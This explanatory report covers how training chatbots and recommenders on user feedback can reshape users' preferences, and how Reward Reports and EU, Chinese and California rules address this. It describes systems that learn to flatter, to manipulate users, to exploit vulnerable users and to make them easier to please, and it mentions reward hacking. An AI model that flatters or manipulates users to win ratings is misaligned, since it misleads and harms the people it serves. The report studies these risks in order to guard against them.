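| Those she would have had without the chatbot | Stays frank, unless she would have come to want reassurance anyway | Can't help her improve on those preferences |
| Those of each week, with no influence on them allowed | Stays frank | May forbid almost everything useful |
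| One set that the developer considers correct | Depends on the set | Somebody has to justify the choice |
| All of them, compared with having no chatbot | Reassures her only if no version of her would be worse off | Often permits nothing but inaction |

Carroll and colleagues think standard RLHF is closest to serving final preferences, because raters judge a response after reading it. A response can therefore score well by persuading them through flattery or false confidence. The match is loose, since they also see a resemblance to the objective that ignores the future. The delayed ratings that Liang and colleagues proposed would reveal a booking that never existed, but they wouldn't reveal this change in preferences, because after a month of reassurance the woman would approve of it in hindsight too.

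Serving a user's earliest preferences prevents good changes as well as bad ones, so it is less safe than it looks. A therapy chatbot tuned to what a patient endorsed at first may keep encouraging habits he would later have questioned. Periodically retraining the reward model may not help, since he may just repeat that he likes things as they are. Serving early preferences can also make someone miserable. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

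Changing the period over which training counts rewards doesn't reliably solve the problem. A longer period allows training to reward slow forms of influence. A shorter one can miss the harm that influence does later, as when a misleading headline gets a click but eventually loses the reader's trust.

All eight objectives either allow influence that people may reasonably object to or rule out too much. The examples are toy problems, so they prove that each objective can fail but don't show how often it would. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without having settled this question.

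### When training rewards changing the user

A chatbot may change its users as a side effect, or because training rewards it for doing so. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike studied when the second happens in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). A recommender that predicts clicks can raise its accuracy by predicting better or by making its users more predictable. They call an incentive *present* if a behaviour would improve the system's score, and *hidden* if the system would not learn that behaviour however long it trained.

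In one test, a program played a game against its own previous move. Cooperating lowered its score by half a point in the current round and raised it by a full point in the next. The researchers trained it only on immediate reward, so it should never have learned to cooperate, and with ordinary training it almost never did. They then added an outer loop that ran many programs side by side and regularly replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. With large groups, the programs often became cooperative. Their own training still used only immediate reward, but those that happened to cooperate had collected more points by the time of the comparison, so the outer loop copied them.

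The researchers also simulated a news recommender. They assumed that people grow more interested in whatever they see, and that those who dislike the recommendations gradually leave. The outer loop made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests further and faster. This happened only among recommenders that were already more than 60% accurate, which suggests that less accurate ones could not exploit the fact that users' interests can be changed.

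Retraining a chatbot creates an incentive to change users if the reward for an answer includes ratings that the same users give later. For example, a chatbot trained to maximise a customer's satisfaction over six months is rewarded for anything it does in January that makes her easier to please in June. Thumbs, hearts and kept edits mostly reward one answer or a short exchange, so an update based on them treats users' current preferences as fixed. Drift can still occur, as in the agreeableness example, where the level rose to 2.5 although no update rewarded the chatbot for making users want more.

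Choosing between finished versions can reward a change in users' tastes even if training did not. Suppose version A's average rating stays at 7.0, while version B's starts at 6.8 and reaches 7.3 after a month because its users have got used to it agreeing with them. A one-day test favours A, but a developer who looks at the last week of a month-long test will pick B. She has selected B partly for its effect on people, and the next version may inherit whatever caused that effect. OpenAI's attention to return visits and Meta's seven-day tests are selection steps of this kind, though neither company's results show that a change in taste decided a release.

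Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the advantage by moving the competing programs between copies of the environment, so that each inherited conditions that another had created. This worked well in the simple tests but not in the news simulation. A chatbot developer could similarly swap two versions between their groups of users halfway through a test.

Training only on immediate reward is not a complete safeguard either. One program with no outer loop cooperated 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs. Its current move usually matched its previous one, so it credited its current cooperation with points that its earlier cooperation had earned.

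### Many users and one model

One person's change of taste matters less if other people's tastes remain varied. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* examines how this variety can disappear. It builds on the model by Ferbach and colleagues, in which each version imitates the outputs that users picked from the previous one. The paper adds the assumption that users' shared preference moves partway towards what the new version produces.

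Suppose a chatbot writes 70% of its answers in style A and 30% in style B, and its users like both equally. If their tastes are fixed, their choices leave this mix unchanged. If their preference moves halfway towards the current mix in each round, they start to favour A only because they see more of it. When $\tau$, the paper's parameter for how sharply people choose, is 2, A's share stays at 70% in the first round, then rises to 74%, 80%, 87% and 93% over the next four. Had B been more common at first, B would have taken over. The paper calls this "winner lock-in".

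Adding enough text from a fixed source to every round leads to the same outcome from any starting point. But even with $\tau=1$, the paper's bound on how much one round of selection can magnify a difference between two models is about 139, so a proof that relies on this bound requires user-selected text to make up less than 1% of the training data. Real systems might converge with a much larger share of user-selected text.

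In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) make a related argument about beliefs. They define lock-in as a state in which some ideas or values dominate and persist while the alternatives fade or vanish. In their model, one AI system and $N-1$ people try to estimate the same unknown quantity, and all gather new evidence each round. The system combines everyone's beliefs, and each person combines the system's answer with her own evidence. She treats that answer as independent, although it already contains her earlier beliefs, so she counts her own evidence twice.

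Let $\lambda_1$ be the weight that the system gives to each person's confidence and $\lambda_2$ the weight that each person gives to the system's. Confidence that goes from the people to the system and back is multiplied by

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2.$$

If this is more than 1, the recycled confidence grows exponentially, while fresh evidence adds only a constant amount per round. Early errors are then never corrected, and the group becomes increasingly certain of a wrong answer. If this is less than 1, everyone converges on the truth. With 100 people and a weight of 0.1 in each direction, the value is exactly 1.

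This threshold depends on how $\lambda_1$ changes with the number of users. If it stays at 0.1, any product with millions of users is far beyond the threshold. If the system averages people's beliefs, so that $\lambda_1=1/(N-1)$, the expression reduces to $\lambda_2$, and lock-in occurs only if people trust the system more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues accept that trust tends to shrink as groups grow. They also note that the model omits forces such as fact-checking and abilities that AI systems acquire without learning from people.

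They then simulated 100 people with GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, and gave them opinions on four questions from a Reddit debating forum. Another copy of the model read all the opinions and answered as an expert. On every question, opinions gathered near one end of the scale. Some convergence was to be expected, because the simulated people were told to trust the expert and received no outside evidence. The simulated people may also have been more conformist than humans. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment on revising stories in which groups of only AI models lost variety, while mixed groups of people and models balanced creativity and variety better.

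The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed a public collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over a year. They measured the variety of ideas in users' messages, mainly on morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over the year among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards on all three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. Among the most active 1% of users, all six estimates of the switches' effect were negative, but only two were statistically significant.

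A new version differs from the old one in many ways besides its more recent human data, and people may start to use it for different tasks. Three dates are also too few to rule out coincidence. The analysis covers what people wrote about, which is only indirect evidence of what they believed. Qiu and colleagues call their results early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred.

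### Natural change, fixed principles and control groups

People's preferences change through experience anyway, and many of those changes are welcome. Krueger and colleagues say they don't want to prevent changes that come from good arguments or evidence, and Carroll and colleagues note that educational and therapy chatbots exist partly to change people. In the agreeableness example, the rise from 1 to 2.5 could mean that users had become dependent on approval, or that people who had never had a patient assistant discovered they liked patience, and the ratings would look the same in both cases.

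A single coefficient may also describe poorly how people's preferences change. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants grew fonder of a cold chatbot and less fond of a warm one. A positive coefficient would predict only the first change.

Freezing preferences has a cost of its own. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model people whose assistants pull them towards an estimate of the values they held in the past. Suppose a person's circumstances $E$ change at a steady speed $v$, and she adjusts her values $V$ to them at rate $w$. Her assistant's estimate catches up with her at rate $\rho$ and pulls her back with strength $\alpha$. Once everything moves at the same speed, the estimate trails her by $v/\rho$. Leaving out chance and the influence of other people, her own speed is then $v=w(E-V)-\alpha v/\rho$, so she trails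 her circumstances by

$$E-V=\frac{v}{w}\Big(1+\frac{\alpha}{\rho}\Big).$$

With $\alpha=0.2$ and $\rho=0.1$, she is three times as far behind as she would be without the assistant. If the estimate barely updates, the gap becomes very large. Tomašev and colleagues therefore favour assistants that adapt, but their model assumes that every situation has a best set of values, and they do not present its results as ethical advice.

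Written principles can anchor training without freezing it if they supply only part of the objective. Suppose a principle fixes the right level of agreeableness at 1 and has a weight of $a$ in each round, while users' current wishes have the rest. Then

$$x_{t+1}=a+(1-a)(1+0.6x_t)=1+0.6(1-a)\,x_t,$$

and the stable level is $1/(1-0.6(1-a))$. With $a=0.5$ this is 1.43 instead of 2.5. The same weight would also rescue the version with a coefficient of 1.2, which would now settle at 2.5 instead of growing without limit.

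The benefit depends on choosing the right principle and applying it consistently. Somebody has to decide that 1 is correct, which in Carroll and colleagues' scheme amounts to picking one set of preferences. If the people or AI judges who apply the principle have grown used to an agreeable chatbot, they may read "don't flatter" more loosely every year. A principle also does little if nobody checks whether the model follows it. OpenAI's Model Spec already included a rule against flattering users when the company released the April 2025 update to ChatGPT.

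Researchers can use a control group to measure how far a chatbot has shifted preferences. If people randomly assigned to go without the chatbot want a level of 1 and its users want 2.5, the chatbot has shifted preferences by 1.5. Researchers can't infer this shift from the gap between what users want and what they get. They also can't infer it from the declining accuracy of old reward models, such as Meta's, because new kinds of answer can also reduce accuracy.

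It may be hard to find people whom AI has not influenced. Even people who have never used a chatbot read text that chatbots wrote and talk to people who use them. In discussing how to keep training data clean, *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) questions whether a human baseline free of AI still exists. If the control group has also shifted, for example to 1.4, the comparison will show an effect of 1.1 and miss the rest.

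Developers can avoid some of this difficulty by giving different groups different amounts of the behaviour. If people used to a level of 0.5 want 1.3 and people used to 2 want 2.2, the slope is 0.6, and extending the line back to zero gives a preferred level of 1. This works only if the relationship is roughly linear and the groups don't influence each other. AI companies could run such trials most easily, as Qiu and colleagues point out. Outsiders could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for randomly chosen volunteers.

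Even an exact measurement of the shift doesn't tell the developer which preferences she should serve. She could ask members of both groups to compare the frank and agreeable versions after using each for some time. If both groups prefer the frank one, she has good reason to release it. If each group prefers the version it is used to, more ratings won't resolve the disagreement, and somebody will have to decide whose preferences count.

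## Documentation and rules for systems that learn from their users

Outsiders can question a developer's choice of whose preferences count only if they know what the chatbot's training rewards. Companies tend to describe a model in a *model card*, a short document about its purpose, training and test results at the time of release. In 2022 Gilbert and colleagues proposed the Reward Report, which a developer keeps revising while the system is in use. The European Union, China and California have since adopted rules that affect this cycle of feedback and retraining, but only China's deal directly with the goals a chatbot's maker may pursue.

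### What goes into a Reward Report

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* sets out a six-section template. The sections cover who runs the system and when the current reward is in force, what the developer wants to achieve, which people and institutions the system affects, how the developer built the system, how they tested it, and how they will oversee it after release.

Much of the template concerns the choice of objective. The developer lists every metric in the reward and any others it uses to tune the system. It separately lists *oversight metrics*, which it monitors but keeps out of the reward, and explains why. It describes known cases of reward hacking in similar systems and how the new system avoids them. It also has to justify retraining on feedback instead of leaving the model fixed or writing rules by hand.

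Some technical questions matter just as much, such as whether the developer reweights, filters or discards any data. Cursor would have had to write that it discarded attempts with invalid tool calls, a choice that led Composer to make more invalid calls. An engineer who had to defend that choice in writing might have noticed the effect sooner.

In the last section, the developer sets a date for the next revision and names events that would require an earlier one, such as a metric leaving its safe range or a group exercising its right to demand an audit. A changelog records what the developer changed, why, and what it learned from running the system.

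A reward report records why the developer chose an objective and what evidence would count against that choice, which a new model card for each version would not. The developer can't write the whole report in advance. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* treats exogenous feedback as unavoidable in practice, because no reward function can cover everything a system changes around it. The developer therefore writes down what it expects, releases the system, and compares the results with those expectations.

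The paper's main example is BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with 175 billion parameters that Meta released in August 2022. Users could mark its replies as biased, inappropriate or out of context, and Meta planned to use these marks in later updates. The researchers prepared the report in correspondence with the chatbot's designers. Writing it led them to ask how often Meta would retrain the model, which outputs would make Meta take it offline, and who could veto its operation. They also published reports on MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program; MovieLens, a film recommender; and Project Flow, which deals with traffic control.

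According to the paper, the method is likely to be most useful where a system's actions have clear and automatic results. Traffic control fits that description better than conversation does, because a badly managed junction causes queues, while a user may respond positively to a chatbot's bad advice.

### An entry for an invented update

Suppose a company adds thumbs-up ratings to the reward for its chatbot. The table shows part of its Reward Report before release and after the first revision, four weeks later. All the figures are invented.

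| Question | Before release | Four weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | More useful everyday answers | Unchanged |
| Metrics in the reward | Helpfulness (weight 1), thumbs-up (weight 0.3, new) | Thumbs-up cut to 0.1 |
| Oversight metrics | None beyond the existing safety tests | Agreement with false claims: 12% in the old version, 21% in the new one |
| Possible sampling bias | Users rate 1% of answers | A tenth of the raters supply half of the ratings |
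| Do the tests predict behaviour after release? | Yes, the new version earned more thumbs-up in a live test | Only partly, since the live test used the same signal as the reward |
| Update trigger | Thumbs-up fall by 5% | Agreement with false claims exceeds 15% |

Every statement in the middle column could be true, and the update would still look safe. The question about oversight metrics might have exposed the problem, because the company has to name something relevant that it checks but does not reward, and it has nothing to name. A reader can then see that the company uses thumbs-up ratings as a training target, evidence for release and its only warning of problems. If the chatbot becomes more flattering, the ratings become less likely to reveal a problem.

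The new trigger is strict enough to be useful. If the company asks 1,000 test questions and the true agreement rate is 12%, the standard error is about 1 percentage point, so chance alone would rarely push the result above 15%. A model that agrees 21% of the time would almost always exceed that threshold.

A careless company could still fill in the form badly by listing return visits as its oversight metric, although flattery may also raise those, as it apparently did in OpenAI's test of HH. A good metric can also become less useful. If the company later trains the chatbot to do well on the same 1,000 questions, a good score shows little about its behaviour elsewhere. The next report would have to list the test under the reward, which would at least make it obvious that the company needs a new test.

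A Reward Report covers the data, the objective, the release tests and the effects on users, but nobody has to write one, and no major developer appears to have adopted the format. In Interconnects' *Three seasons of RL*, Lambert links the slow uptake to confusion about what reinforcement learning does in modern machine learning. In *Deep RL Course*, he gives a simpler reason, which is that many of the most influential systems belong to private companies that face little regulation. The public is left to document them, so he invites volunteers to contribute reports to an open collection. But volunteers can't see a company's reward weights or unpublished test results, and the invented entry depended on both.

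### The EU's rule on feedback loops

The EU's AI Act is unusual in mentioning feedback loops explicitly. Article 15(4), as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, applies to high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after release. Providers must develop these systems to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the input for future operations. They must also take suitable measures against any feedback loops that remain.

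Suppose a hiring tool ranks graduates of one college too low, and the employer interviews only the people it recommends. The employer never finds out how well the others would have done, so the next version's training data can't correct the mistake. The rule is meant for feedback loops like this one, which the employer could break by interviewing a few randomly chosen low-ranked applicants. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes the general problem as a change in the data caused by the model's own outputs. For RLHF, Article 15(4) covers the training data and, through them, some effects on users, but it doesn't specify what developers should reward.

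Most chatbots probably fall outside it because they are not high-risk in the Act's sense. The high-risk category covers certain regulated products and the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and access to education. A general assistant or companion is not on that list merely because people depend on it. Remembering personal details, such as a user's divorce, does not by itself make a chatbot high-risk either. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III*, a law firm's edition of that part of the Act, includes a rule that systems that profile people are always high-risk, but the rule applies only to systems already listed in Annex III.

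The meaning of "continue to learn" is also unclear. ChatGPT's parameters stay fixed between updates, so OpenAI could describe each version as a finished product. According to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws, the Act also exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market. A company might claim that exemption for training its next version. But Article 15(4) concerns how a provider develops the system it sells, so the claim would be weak once a high-risk version was on the market.

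Providers of chatbots that do fall within the rule have more time to prepare. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Even then, the wording may not cover the changes that repeated RLHF can cause. If users come to like agreement and the next version agrees with them more, a provider could deny that the answers are biased because they match what users want. The Act's requirement to report serious incidents wouldn't help much either, because it covers events such as a death or serious damage to health, and a slow change in users' taste produces no single event to report.

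### China's rules on human-like services

China's rules, in force since 15 July 2026, cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of talking to provide continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) notes that they exclude customer service, work assistants, education and similar uses unless these involve such interaction. The rules would cover companions like Meta's characters if a company offered them in China, but not coding agents like Cursor's. It is less clear whether they would cover a general assistant that some people treat as a friend.

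The Tokyo law firm シティユーワ法律事務所 published a Japanese translation of the full text, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Article 8 bans pandering to users so much that they become emotionally dependent or addicted and their real relationships suffer. On a natural reading, a regulator would have to show dependence and damage to relationships as well as flattery. Cheng and colleagues measured something close to that damage when they found that people who received flattering advice were less willing to make amends. Another clause bans emotional manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions against their own interests.

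Article 10 comes closest to regulating the training objective. It forbids providers from making addiction, control of users' minds or the replacement of social contact a goal of the service. This would plainly rule out an explicit reward for dependence, but few companies would write one. Meta trained its characters for engagement and could say that its goal was enjoyable conversation. Whether Article 10 restricts a reward for engagement depends on whether regulators judge a goal by the company's stated purpose or by what its training foreseeably produces.

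The final rules on training data are weaker than the draft. The draft that China's internet regulator, 国家互联网信息办公室 (2025), published in December required providers to get a user's separate consent before training on any of their conversations. The final version requires it only for conversations that contain sensitive personal information. A conversation about an illness would presumably qualify, but a thumbs-up on a joke would not. Providers must also check synthetic training data for safety and guard against data poisoning. Article 11 also requires them to update their data regularly to improve the service, so the rules do not discourage retraining as such.

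Consent protects a user's privacy better than it protects her from what the model learns. If she refuses, the company can still train on other people's conversations and give her the resulting model. Consent can also skew the data towards heavy users, as uneven rating does. Suppose 5% of users are strongly attached to a companion, have five times as many conversations as the rest and agree to training three times as often. They would supply 44% of the conversations used for training. The share would be lower if attached users instead guarded their privacy more closely than others.

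Other duties concern effects on users. A provider that notices signs of dependence must remind the user that she is talking to an AI, and it must prompt her to watch the time after every two hours of continuous use. (The draft rules would have required a prompt to take a break.) When she asks to leave, the service must stop and not keep her talking. This duty would cover many of the manipulative farewells that De Freitas and colleagues found on companion apps. Providers may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors.

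Detecting dependence is itself risky, because a model that can tell which users are vulnerable can learn to exploit them, as Williams and colleagues found. A provider would be wise to use dependence signals for reminders and checks, and to keep them out of any model it trains on user approval.

The rules require a safety assessment before a provider launches a service or adds a related feature, and again when the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 active users a month. The assessment covers training data, time spent, users' ages and the handling of crises, but the rules do not specifically require a test for flattery. Routine retraining might not require a new assessment, because a change to an existing service requires one mainly when new technology alters the service significantly. An update like ChatGPT's in April 2025, which changed the rewards without adding a companion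 feature, could therefore go without one. Providers must still set safety requirements for upgrades and correct systematic errors, but these duties leave more to their judgement.

ByteDance's Doubao, Alibaba's Qwen and Tencent's Yuanbao announced that they would suspend custom agents and companion features before the rules' deadline, according to The Straits Times' *‘Like my lover’: Chinese users bid farewell to AI companions*. Some users grieved publicly, including one who had spent more than two years with a companion and described it as family. Their reaction shows how strong the attachments were, and that ending a service abruptly can hurt the people the rules are meant to protect.

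### California's law on companion chatbots

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which the governor approved on 13 October 2025, imposes narrower duties. *Senate Third Reading SB 243* (2025), the Legislature's analysis for lawmakers, describes the bill's aim as reducing emotional manipulation by companion chatbots, particularly in their responses to self-harm and suicidal thoughts.

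Operators must tell users that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might take it for a human. They must also have a protocol for dealing with suicidal thoughts and give extra protections to users they know are minors. From 1 July 2027 they must report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish data from the reports. Anyone injured because an operator broke the law can sue.

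According to AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* (2025), the enacted law provides for notices, self-harm protocols, reporting, protections for minors and civil remedies. None of these provisions limits rewards for engagement, so an operator can comply with all of them and still train its chatbot to make conversations as long as possible. The law addresses effects on users, mostly in crises, but does not regulate the training data, the objective or most release tests. The annual reports might show a rise in crises after an update, but too late to stop it.

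*价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026) compares the Chinese draft with the California law and a similar one in New York. It describes the American approach as letting adults decide what kind of relationship they want with a chatbot, with the law intervening only in extreme cases. The Chinese approach assumes that users are vulnerable and tries to protect their other relationships. Repeated retraining complicates the American approach, because a user can choose whether to talk to a companion but has little say in how approval from her and other people will change it. The difficulty with the Chinese approach is that somebody has to decide which attachments are unhealthy, and some of Doubao's users would have disagreed with those decisions.

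### Cost, secrecy and enforcement

A developer that retrains often doesn't need to write a new report for every checkpoint. The workload would be a serious problem, since nobody could write a thoughtful report on each one that Cursor releases. The developer can instead revise its report when it changes a reward, a data source or a release test, or when an oversight metric crosses its limit, and let software record the routine updates. The model could still drift while everything else stays the same, so the developer also needs to compare the current version with an old one on a fixed date.

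Legal duties are less flexible. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, warned that the draft rules could impose significant new burdens on makers of companions and chatbots. The final rules require an assessment at launch for services of any size, which is a heavier burden for a small company than for Tencent. Exempting small services would reduce that burden, but a small companion app can still have thousands of deeply attached users.

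Secrecy is harder to overcome, because a company may regard its reward weights as a commercial secret and publishing them could help people manipulate the ratings. But regulators can review documents that aren't published. Chinese providers file their assessments with provincial authorities, and Gilbert and colleagues proposed trade regulators such as the US Federal Trade Commission as one of the main audiences for Reward Reports. They hoped standardised reports would eventually become part of a certification procedure. A public version could leave out the weights and still disclose that the reward and the release test both rely on thumbs-up ratings, which was the most important fact in the invented entry. Outsiders would then have to trust the regulator to notice anything else that mattered in the parts left out.

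Enforcement depends on definitions that a regulator can apply. 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise China's final rules for defining terms loosely and leaving it unclear which companies in a supply chain are responsible. They propose separating the duties of direct and indirect providers, and considering a person's mental state when deciding who needs special protection. The present rules rely mainly on age, which would miss a middle-aged gambler looking for encouragement. 郭 (2026) reports in *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* that Chen Liang, the dean of an AI law school, expects the rules to move companies away from maximising user "stickiness". In the same article, Fan Kefeng of a national standards institute says regulators still need to work out detailed measures and supporting standards.

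The fines are small for a company the size of ByteDance. They range from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan in serious cases or when a provider refuses to correct a violation, and they can reach 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if the violation harms someone's life or health. Authorities can also suspend new registrations or order a provider to stop the service, which is a much greater threat.

Even a strong penalty does little if nobody can prove the violation. Heavy use alone doesn't show that a chatbot made people dependent, and regulators usually have no control group. Chinese authorities can order a safety assessment, which must include how long people use the service but doesn't have to estimate how they would have fared without it.
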